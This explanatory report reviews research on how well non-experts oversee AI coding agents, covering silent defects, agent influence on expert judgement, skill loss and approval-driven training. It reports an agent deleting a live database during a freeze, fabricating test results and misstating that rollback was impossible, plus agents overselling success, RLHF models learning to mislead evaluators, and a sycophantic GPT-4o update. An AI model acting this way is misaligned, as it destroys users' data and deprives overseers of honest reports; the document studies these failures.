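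Ma and colleagues found a related weakness in a study without the AI. Their 20 participants reviewed a plan and a notebook, both with planted defects. Most participants caught most of the defects that the text stated openly. For example, 70% objected that the analysis of a software tool left out employees who didn't use it. But the notebook also reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. None of the 20, including the data scientists, pointed out that the reported numbers undermined this explanation.

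Virk and Liu ran a second survey with 18 people to test whether the way the AI's work was presented had caused people to miss flaws. Everyone saw the AI's method as separate, titled steps, and for half of the tasks each step also listed two alternatives the AI could have chosen. The steps seemed to help with one flaw, where the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 and tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this with the steps alone, four of nine with steps and alternatives, and five of ten in the original survey. With groups this small, the improvement from five of ten to eight of nine could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.14). For other flaws the steps made no substantial difference.

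The alternatives had mixed effects. On four tasks, participants who saw them found the most flaws by a wide margin, although the flaws had little to do with the alternatives listed. On three others, they found fewer flaws than with steps alone. In one of those three, the original analysis used mean squared error to evaluate a sales forecast and got about 134 million. A marketer can't tell from that number whether the forecast is good. The alternatives for this task included a measure that runs from 0% to 100%. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. Perhaps a list of options makes people think harder about easy material and tires them on hard material, but the survey is too small to test that.

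### Confidence as a warning sign

Participants in the programming experiment were usually confident even when they had missed the defect. They rated their confidence out of five after each job, and gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed it (79%). Rechecking only the jobs rated 3 or lower would have covered just nine of those 43 cases.

Participants' confidence also varied little with how hard a defect was to find. It averaged 4.1 on the class-times job, which one person in twelve got right, and 4.5 on the billing job, which nine in twelve got right. After participants saw their first-round results, their average confidence on silent-defect jobs fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. These results would make sense if people base their confidence on whether the code runs, the checks pass and the output looks reasonable,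 because a silent defect affects none of these.

Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a slightly better guide to whether they had caught a defect. Sixteen participants caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher for the one they caught. But a rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants also gave the ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

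The results for trust were similar to those for confidence. Before the data task, Ma and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating it to AI. Those with more trust ended the session more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid.

Distrusting the agent didn't keep users from missing its errors. The designer with the lowest trust score said she didn't understand the agent's work and couldn't really pick out issues, but would keep reading. She rated her confidence in the result at one out of five, which was fair for a notebook with a validity score of 38%, but she still didn't know what to fix.

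Novices also tended to overestimate how closely they supervised the agent. Before the session, participants rated how much human involvement agents need in their usual work, and the researchers later rated how involved each person had been. Seven of the twelve novices claimed more involvement than they showed, and none claimed less. The comparison is a little unfair because people may supervise familiar work more closely than an unfamiliar task. Still, employers should not rely heavily on staff who say they review their agents' work.

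### Choices with no right answer

In all of these tasks, someone with enough skill could have pointed to a mistake. Professional work also includes choices where more than one answer is defensible. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

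In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in October 2026 with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of actions. Participants spent about an hour using Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

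On the way they faced four choices of method. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, participants could:

- measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost
- compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels after adjusting for other differences
- assess the whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the service
- count every farm equally or weight farms by how much they produce

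A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch sides if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Participants sided with the agent on 86% of the choices of method, where chance would give 50%. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

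Neither option was wrong, so this isn't overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed, so the result can't be explained only by experts with no strong view, who lose little by going along with a well-argued suggestion. Some participants may have found the agent's case convincing, and the trial can't separate persuasion from compliance.

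The choices also affected the result. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's leanings on method alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's leaning on the recommendation itself had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect, of about 17 percentage points. Experts seem able to resist an agent's conclusion more easily than the method that leads to it. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but the main effect is far too large for that to explain it.

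IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably weakened the effect. Expertise therefore does not guarantee independent judgement, though it does at least let a person see that there is a choice to make. In the attrition task, one such choice was the rule for who counts as a leaver, and only one novice in ten could even explain which features their model used.

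Users still have good reason to go along with the agent. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. IT之家 doesn't explain how the researchers chose the people who worked without the agent, so part of the gap may come from differences between the groups. Even a much smaller gap would mean that the agent prevented many real errors while making judgement calls.

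That may be a good trade-off for a single cooperative, but IT之家 reports that the researchers worry about many teams using the same model. If the model always favors yield per hectare, ten teams may reach the same conclusion and treat their agreement as confirmation, even though all ten studies share the same untested preference.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Participants in these studies mostly lacked a specific idea of what to question. Carelessness explains little of what went wrong, since the programmers ran extra checks, the marketers wrote out the AI's method before criticising it, and the analysts could recall what they had decided. If this is right, asking users to pay more attention will help less than telling them which entry to try, which number to compare with which sentence, or which decision the agent has made on their behalf.

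In some respects, the experiments made checking easier than it usually is. A third of the programming jobs contained a silent defect and another third failed visibly, so participants got more reminders that the agent could be wrong than users of a more reliable agent do. In an interview study that preceded the experiment, one person said they checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

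Other features of the studies made checking harder, or at least less worthwhile. Nothing depended on the gym's software, and one participant said the jobs felt low-stakes and they would check important work more. The marketers couldn't ask a colleague or try a recommendation on a small scale. Over several weeks, a shop owner may hear from a customer that the site dropped a booking, and some silent defects become visible this way, though the open database probably wouldn't.

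The 39% resolution rate in the programming experiment is an average over six defects that the researchers chose and planted, and a different six could have made it much higher or lower. The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy, because every participant faced defects from the same set. The models produced the leakage and marketing flaws themselves, so those errors are more realistic, but the researchers still selected tasks in which they knew the AI would go wrong.

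Nobody in these studies was quite in the shop owner's position. The programmers all knew some Python. The marketers had no programming background, but they read finished descriptions and did not work with an agent. The designers in the attrition study come closest, since they used an agent for work outside their field, but they had half an hour and would not have to rely on the result afterward. The studies also can't show how often agents leave such errors in the work people give them outside a study, because measuring that requires records of real use.

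## How non-experts use and check agents in practice

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people ran with Claude Code, a coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified the transcripts, and the researchers checked some of its labels against automatic logs, such as records of whether any code had changed.

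### Expertise and success

Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. Job titles didn't count, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they could say which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the month-end case it gets wrong.

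The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. In the booking-site example, the owner would decide whether customers can cancel, and the agent would decide who can read the database.

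The agent did less work per prompt for novices than for experts. In a typical novice session, each prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. Novices therefore had more chances to step in for the same amount of work, but these chances only help users who can tell when to step in.

Anthropic measured success in two ways. For judged success, a model read the transcript and decided whether the user had achieved their goal. Verified success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to the project) or the user's explicit confirmation.

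| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other ratings) |

"Trouble" means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. "Abandoned" means the session failed and nobody wrote any code. The rates come from comparing sessions that had similar work, value, subject and date, and whose users had the same broad kind of occupation. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the task seems to bring most of the benefit.

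Some of the gap in verified success may come from how Anthropic measured it. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert to the classifier, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. This problem affects the gap in partial success less because partial success doesn't require hard evidence, but a model still inferred both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript.

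### Knowing the problem or knowing code

People outside software reached verified success almost as often as software workers, in 26% of sessions compared with 30%. In sessions that changed code, the rates were 29% and 34%, and the rates of at least partial success were 88% and 89%. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, though Anthropic notes that they may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

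Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters more than being able to write code. For example, an accountant can check a Python script by running it on last month's books and comparing the total with one they already trust. They don't need to read the code to do this, so they don't count as a non-expert at this task.

The shop owner also knows the problem, in that they know how appointments work and would notice a double booking. But running a shop doesn't teach a person that a server can send records to strangers. If Anthropic is right, people who can't program may oversee an agent well when its errors show up in their own field, but have difficulty with errors that don't.

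A lawyer or manager who chose to use a programming tool in 2025 probably knew more about computers than most of their colleagues. Also, the model could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

### Defects in sessions that look successful

When the agent finishes, the owner makes a test booking and types "great, it works". The booking site would probably count as a verified success, because the transcript contains this explicit confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see what happened afterwards, including whether anyone used the code.

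A session can look better when the user misses a defect, because a user's complaint counts as evidence of failure. An experienced developer who spotted the open database would object, and the classifier would record trouble, while the shop owner would say nothing. The small gap between occupations is therefore weak evidence that people outside software get equally sound work.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) also examined the code. The researchers collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with agents and records who wrote each line of code. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The researchers then ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for insecure patterns, on the project before and after each commit.

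In the sessions classed as vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Those commits introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents both wrote code and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. At these rates, a website of 5,000 lines would average about 2.4 findings if an agent wrote it and 0.6 if a person did.

Users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, and this share hardly varied with how much of the code the agent wrote. Perhaps they objected mainly to what they could see. They kept 65% of the agent's lines when vibe coding, compared with 56% in shared work. Baumann and colleagues say this difference could reflect either better output or less scrutiny.

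The comparison doesn't show that agents write less secure code for the same job. People may give agents whole projects that tend to have such flaws, such as web applications, and write other software themselves. Scanners also raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Semgrep might well miss the booking site's defect, because a missing login check leaves no insecure line to match. The developers had agreed to publish their sessions, so they may be more careful than most users.

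Users can't always rely on the agent's own account of its work either. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions. This is rare, but non-experts are less likely than experts to notice it.

### What people say they check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting an AI, comparing 54 people with no programming background, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and the table gives the median ratings.

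| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It lets me build software I could not have built otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| The code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If there is an error, I prompt again and don't debug by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
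| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The answers to the first statement support the premise that delegation is most valuable to people who can't do the task themselves. The differences between groups on hidden problems, careful review and running the code once could easily be due to chance. Non-developers were about as aware as professionals that the code might be wrong, but were more likely to give up when they couldn't understand it.

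The groups also differed in how often they said they check code before using it. About 45% of professionals said "always", while the most common answer among novices was "often". The only respondents who answered "never" were non-developers.

Programming practice seems to explain much of this. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people coded and how long they had used AI tools, the group a person belonged to no longer predicted how often they checked. People who spent more hours coding without AI checked more often, whereas hours spent prompting made almost no difference. That fits the programming experiment described earlier, in which people who often delegated to AI were no better at resolving silent defects.

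Respondents may interpret "carefully" differently. A non-developer who clicks every button and a professional who reads every line can both give that statement a 4. People also overstate their oversight, as over half of the novices in the staff-attrition study did. Three quarters of the respondents used ChatGPT, so many may have been copying code from a chatbot, which leaves the user more steps to inspect than an agent does.

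### What people check when someone is watching

In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) observed 19 university students who had an hour to build a budgeting website with Replit, a service that builds applications from prompts and doesn't display the code by default. Nine were taking an introductory programming course and ten an advanced software engineering course.

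Students mostly checked the website by using it. In 92% of their 1,164 interactions with it, they tried ordinary inputs, such as adding an expense. They tested an unusual case, such as a negative number or an empty field, in only 26 interactions (2%). The refund that exposed the billing defect in the programming experiment was also an unusual case. No student wrote a unit test, a small automatic check on one part of the code.

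The advanced students were only slightly more likely to test unusual cases (six of ten tried at least one, compared with four of nine beginners). The two groups differed more in what they did after finding a problem. Nine of the ten advanced students read code or error logs, compared with four of the nine beginners, and seven referred to specific code in their prompts, compared with one beginner. Debugging requests with almost no useful detail, such as "it's still not working", made up on average 29% of a beginner's prompts and 8% of an advanced student's.

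Students may have had little time to look for silent failures because they were busy fixing visible ones. They used 61% of their prompts for debugging, and Geng and colleagues suggest that many never got the basic features stable enough to test anything else. Newer agents probably fail visibly less often. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in about six months, although people were also using the agent for other kinds of work. A student repeating the exercise today might have more time to test unusual cases but less reason to suspect a problem.

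Professionals check an agent's work differently when they know the field. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers with at least three years of experience using agents on tasks they chose. The nine working in their own field reviewed every change the agent made.

Three others let the agent lead on unfamiliar work and didn't necessarily read its code. One was building a login system and checked it by using the interface, as the shop owner did. But this developer also reviewed the agent's 70-step plan, made sure each part could be tested, and never let the agent take more than six steps at once. Another developer refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger to trace faulty behaviour. Outside their field, these developers looked at the same visible results as a non-expert,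 but they could still rely on general habits.

Thirteen people are too few to show how developers in general behave, especially as they knew researchers were watching. Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers. They recruited them through AI-related software projects, so the group was probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers. Even so, none of them thought an agent could replace human decision-making, and 65 said their own expertise was critical to using agents well.

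A non-expert could copy some of these habits. Asking for one feature at a time and trying it before moving on takes no knowledge of code and makes it easier to tell which change broke something. But it wouldn't reveal the open database, because each feature would appear to work.

### Approving and interrupting

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this in Claude Code, which at the time required approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

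Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the user.) Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy: people stop approving each step and instead watch and intervene when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

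In this study, experience means the number of sessions, not skill. Someone could run 750 sessions without learning what a login check is. If that person turns on automatic approval as readily as a developer does, they lose the approval prompts without gaining a developer's sense of when to step in. The published figures don't separate developers from other users, so it is unclear how often this happens.

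Users' reasons for interrupting an agent suggest that expertise could matter. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, which a non-expert often can't do. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and anyone can notice when an agent has stalled. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and compare the results. It expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

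An agent could make up for some of this by asking questions, but the evidence on how often agents do so conflicts. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. In the open-source sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, it asked in only about 3% of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted it. They call the difference surprising but don't explain it. Frequent questions would help the shop owner only if one of them was about who should be able to read the customer records.

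In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most approval prompts on its individual and team plans with an automated check, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The earlier figures therefore describe people who had to choose to stop approving each action, which many new users no longer have to do.

### When an agent destroys a user's data

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live company database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was documenting his experiment with the agent on social media. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything.

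Lemkin isn't a clear example of a non-expert. Fortune calls him a software engineer, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes him as the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs. But like any non-expert, he had to decide how far to believe an agent's account of its own work.

He had warnings before the deletion. By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", though he was still positive about the product overall. He needed no programming skill to see that the agent had made changes he hadn't asked for. A cautious user could have responded by making a separate copy of the data, or by no longer using the agent on a live database.

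Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day. When he asked, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation. But it had also fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, so its earlier reports were poor evidence that nothing was wrong. Opening the database to see whether a few familiar records were still there was a more reliable check.

The agent then said, wrongly, that it couldn't restore the data. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that restores an earlier version of a project, including its database. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. The blogger Vanlightly writes that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

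Lemkin's freeze didn't stop the agent, and he was told that a rollback wouldn't work. A user with no technical background could have tested both before trusting the agent with real data, by declaring a freeze on a practice project, asking for a small change and then trying to undo it.

A few days after hearing of Lemkin's case, Vanlightly came across another. Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was just trying it out. Someone testing a new tool can avoid this kind of loss by giving it a folder with copies of their files.

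Destructive actions like these appear to be a small share of what agents do. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if the risk were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions per job would take at least one irreversible action in most jobs. Most of those actions would be harmless, since a user whose agent emails a customer usually wanted it to.

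Both deletions were visible once the user looked for the data. Public incident reports probably overrepresent visible failures, because people can only report what they notice. If an AI-built site exposes its customers' records, the owner may first hear about it from a customer, a security researcher or someone demanding money. Anyone who opened the right address without logging in could have seen the problem from the day the site went online.

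## How delegation can weaken the check over time

After a year with the agent, the shop owner may be no better at finding an open database, and two feedback loops could make the problem worse. First, people who delegate a task get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging the result. Second, if developers train agents on the approval of people who can't tell good work from bad, the agents may get better at producing work that only looks good.

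### The operator who only watches

The user's loop predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handled normal operation and a person took over when something went wrong. An operator who has spent months watching a screen is out of practice when the alarm sounds, but needs more skill than usual because the situation is unusual.

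Knowledge, like manual skill, fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they develop knowledge of a process only by applying that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked. At the time, former manual operators were supervising the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack the skills those plants relied on.

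An experienced developer who now supervises agents is like the former manual operator, and a junior developer who has delegated from the start is like the later generation. The shop owner is like neither. They had no programming skill to lose, and delegating doesn't build any.

Bainbridge described two problems that practice wouldn't solve. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. An automatic system can also hide the early signs of a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but an agent that leaves silent defects does not fail that way.

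### What people learn while an AI does the work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning. Their randomised trial, published by Anthropic, involved 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. Participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mainly on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills a person needs to check an AI's code.

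The engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic suspects that those who coded by hand learnt to debug because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Scores within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

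| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions and ended up delegating everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
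| Relied on the AI to debug or verify the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who handed the checking to the AI learnt the least and took the longest. But these groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been more able or curious to begin with.

An agent leaves the user even less to do than a sidebar assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students create a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent helped students with the initial task, but they understood their code less well and were not prepared to extend it without the agent. Students noticed their weaker understanding and still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Users' own preferences are therefore unlikely to stop the cycle in which delegation weakens their understanding and makes them more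 dependent on the agent.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a much larger sample. In its better-controlled experiment, 585 people worked through 11 fraction problems, with GPT-5 available to some participants, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who'd had access to GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and the AI was removed without warning, so some of the drop may be lost motivation rather than lost skill.

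People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the problems, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group, who never had it. Ignoring an AI is unlikely to teach anyone fractions, so some of these differences must come from who chose which approach, and they don't show that asking for answers lowered scores.

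Other experiments found little or no harm. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could buy hints. Final accuracy was the same whether or not people had had hints, but those who had had cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. Improvement was correlated with how long people thought before asking for help, not with how often they asked. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that less educated participants kept a modest part of their gains after losing access to the AI.

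These experiments all measured people shortly after they had used the AI. Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study at several centres in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed in the meantime, and the paper concludes that research has not yet established lasting skill loss.

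Employers could also have trouble noticing such a loss. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). After the unaided round, participants who had earlier received AI help rated their own success higher than those who had never received it, though they had not performed reliably better. A manager who picks reviewers by the quality of their AI-assisted work could therefore choose people who are worse at judging work without AI.

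### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent's stream of requests tires the user, who stops reading them closely. Because the agent rarely needs correcting, the user also gets out of practice and loses track of what the agent is doing. The user is then least prepared when a rare, serious error occurs.

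This goes further than the experiments, most of which studied people who had an AI do their work, not people who spent months overseeing one. Reviewing an agent's code could itself be practice, but Bainbridge argues that practice needs feedback, and a reviewer who approves a silent defect doesn't find out that they were wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions while the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time. That is plausible for how well users pay attention, but less clear for what they know about particular defects. For example, a user who has learnt to check for an open database can use the same check on the work of next year's agent.

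Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from each task they delegate, but points out that companies pay engineers to deliver software, not to learn. An engineer who finishes more tasks may also learn more in total. In Anthropic's trial, the AI group scored about three quarters as high as the other group. If learning adds up across tasks, they would have needed to do a third more tasks in the same time to catch up, but they were only about 9% faster. Goedecke notes that half of them spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and that the rest were 25% faster, which would close most of the gap. The trial also used GPT-4o, already an old model. A current agent could save much more time, but it would also leave the user fewer errors to learn from.

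Users may not need all of their old skills. Anthropic expects that remembering function syntax will matter less than designing systems, and the accountant in the earlier example could check a script without reading its code. The skills worth protecting are the ones that checking requires, but debugging is one of those, and it suffered most in the trial.

### How approval can reward the wrong work

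The model's loop starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. Developers want correct work, but the ratings only record what people approve of.

Suppose an agent can build booking sites carefully or quickly. Of every 100 careful sites, 80 are sound, 5 have a silent defect and 15 are visibly broken, perhaps because the login check sometimes locks customers out. Of every 100 quick sites, 55 are sound, 40 have a silent defect and 5 are visibly broken. Raters approve every sound site, reject every visibly broken one, and approve any site whose silent defect they miss. The table uses the detection rates from the earlier cost example and adds a shop owner who finds no silent defects.

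| Rater | Silent defects caught | Careful sites approved | Quick sites approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop owner | 0% | 85 | 95 |
| Beginner programmer | 16.7% | 84 | 88 |
| Advanced programmer | 57% | 82 | 72 |

Advanced programmers would push the agent towards the careful way, and beginners and shop owners towards the quick way. The direction changes at a detection rate of about 29%.

Suppose the agent at first builds half its sites each way, and each new version builds the two kinds in proportion to how many of each the raters approved. With shop owners as raters, the share of quick sites rises from 50% to 53% after one round of training and to 90% after 20. Over the 20 rounds, approval rises from 90% to 94%, but the share of sound sites falls from 67.5% to about 57%. A developer who tracked only approval would think the agent was improving. This can happen even if the agent has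 no intention to mislead.

The two loops could also reinforce each other. If years of delegation lowered the raters' detection rate from 57% to below 29%, the same training procedure would start making the agent worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which tired users approve whatever reads fluently, developers count the approvals as success, and training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a potential loop, not one observed from start to finish.

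### Experiments with approval as the target

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

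| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the outputs barely more correct, if at all. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward they could pass all of the evaluator's tests and were harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

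A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on much of this. It found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The model that scored the answers during training didn't see the story at all. With the full text and a newer model, Llama 3.1, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the harmful effect disappeared.

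With the newer model and the old truncation, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training score rose, so truncation alone can't explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that truncation is common in practice and that they withheld the story to imitate judges who don't have time to check a long text.

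Approval from a judge without the story is a reasonable stand-in for a non-expert's approval, since the judge is in much the same position as the shop owner. But the model often couldn't have answered correctly, whereas an agent building a booking site can add a login check. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an agent could also do the work honestly.

Newer models may fabricate citations because training rewards answers that cite more, but the evidence doesn't settle this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A scoring model given only surface features rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, because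 they cited more. However, a model that has learnt to follow instructions might invent citations simply because the user asked for some. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and proving it would require changing the reward during training.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had started to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too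 much on short-term feedback.

Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The OpenAI case is better evidence than the small-model experiments that user approval can make a real product worse. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed other things, such as how the model used memory. Flattery is also fairly easy to notice, and OpenAI reversed the update within days, whereas users could go on approving a hidden defect for much longer.

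### What would break each loop

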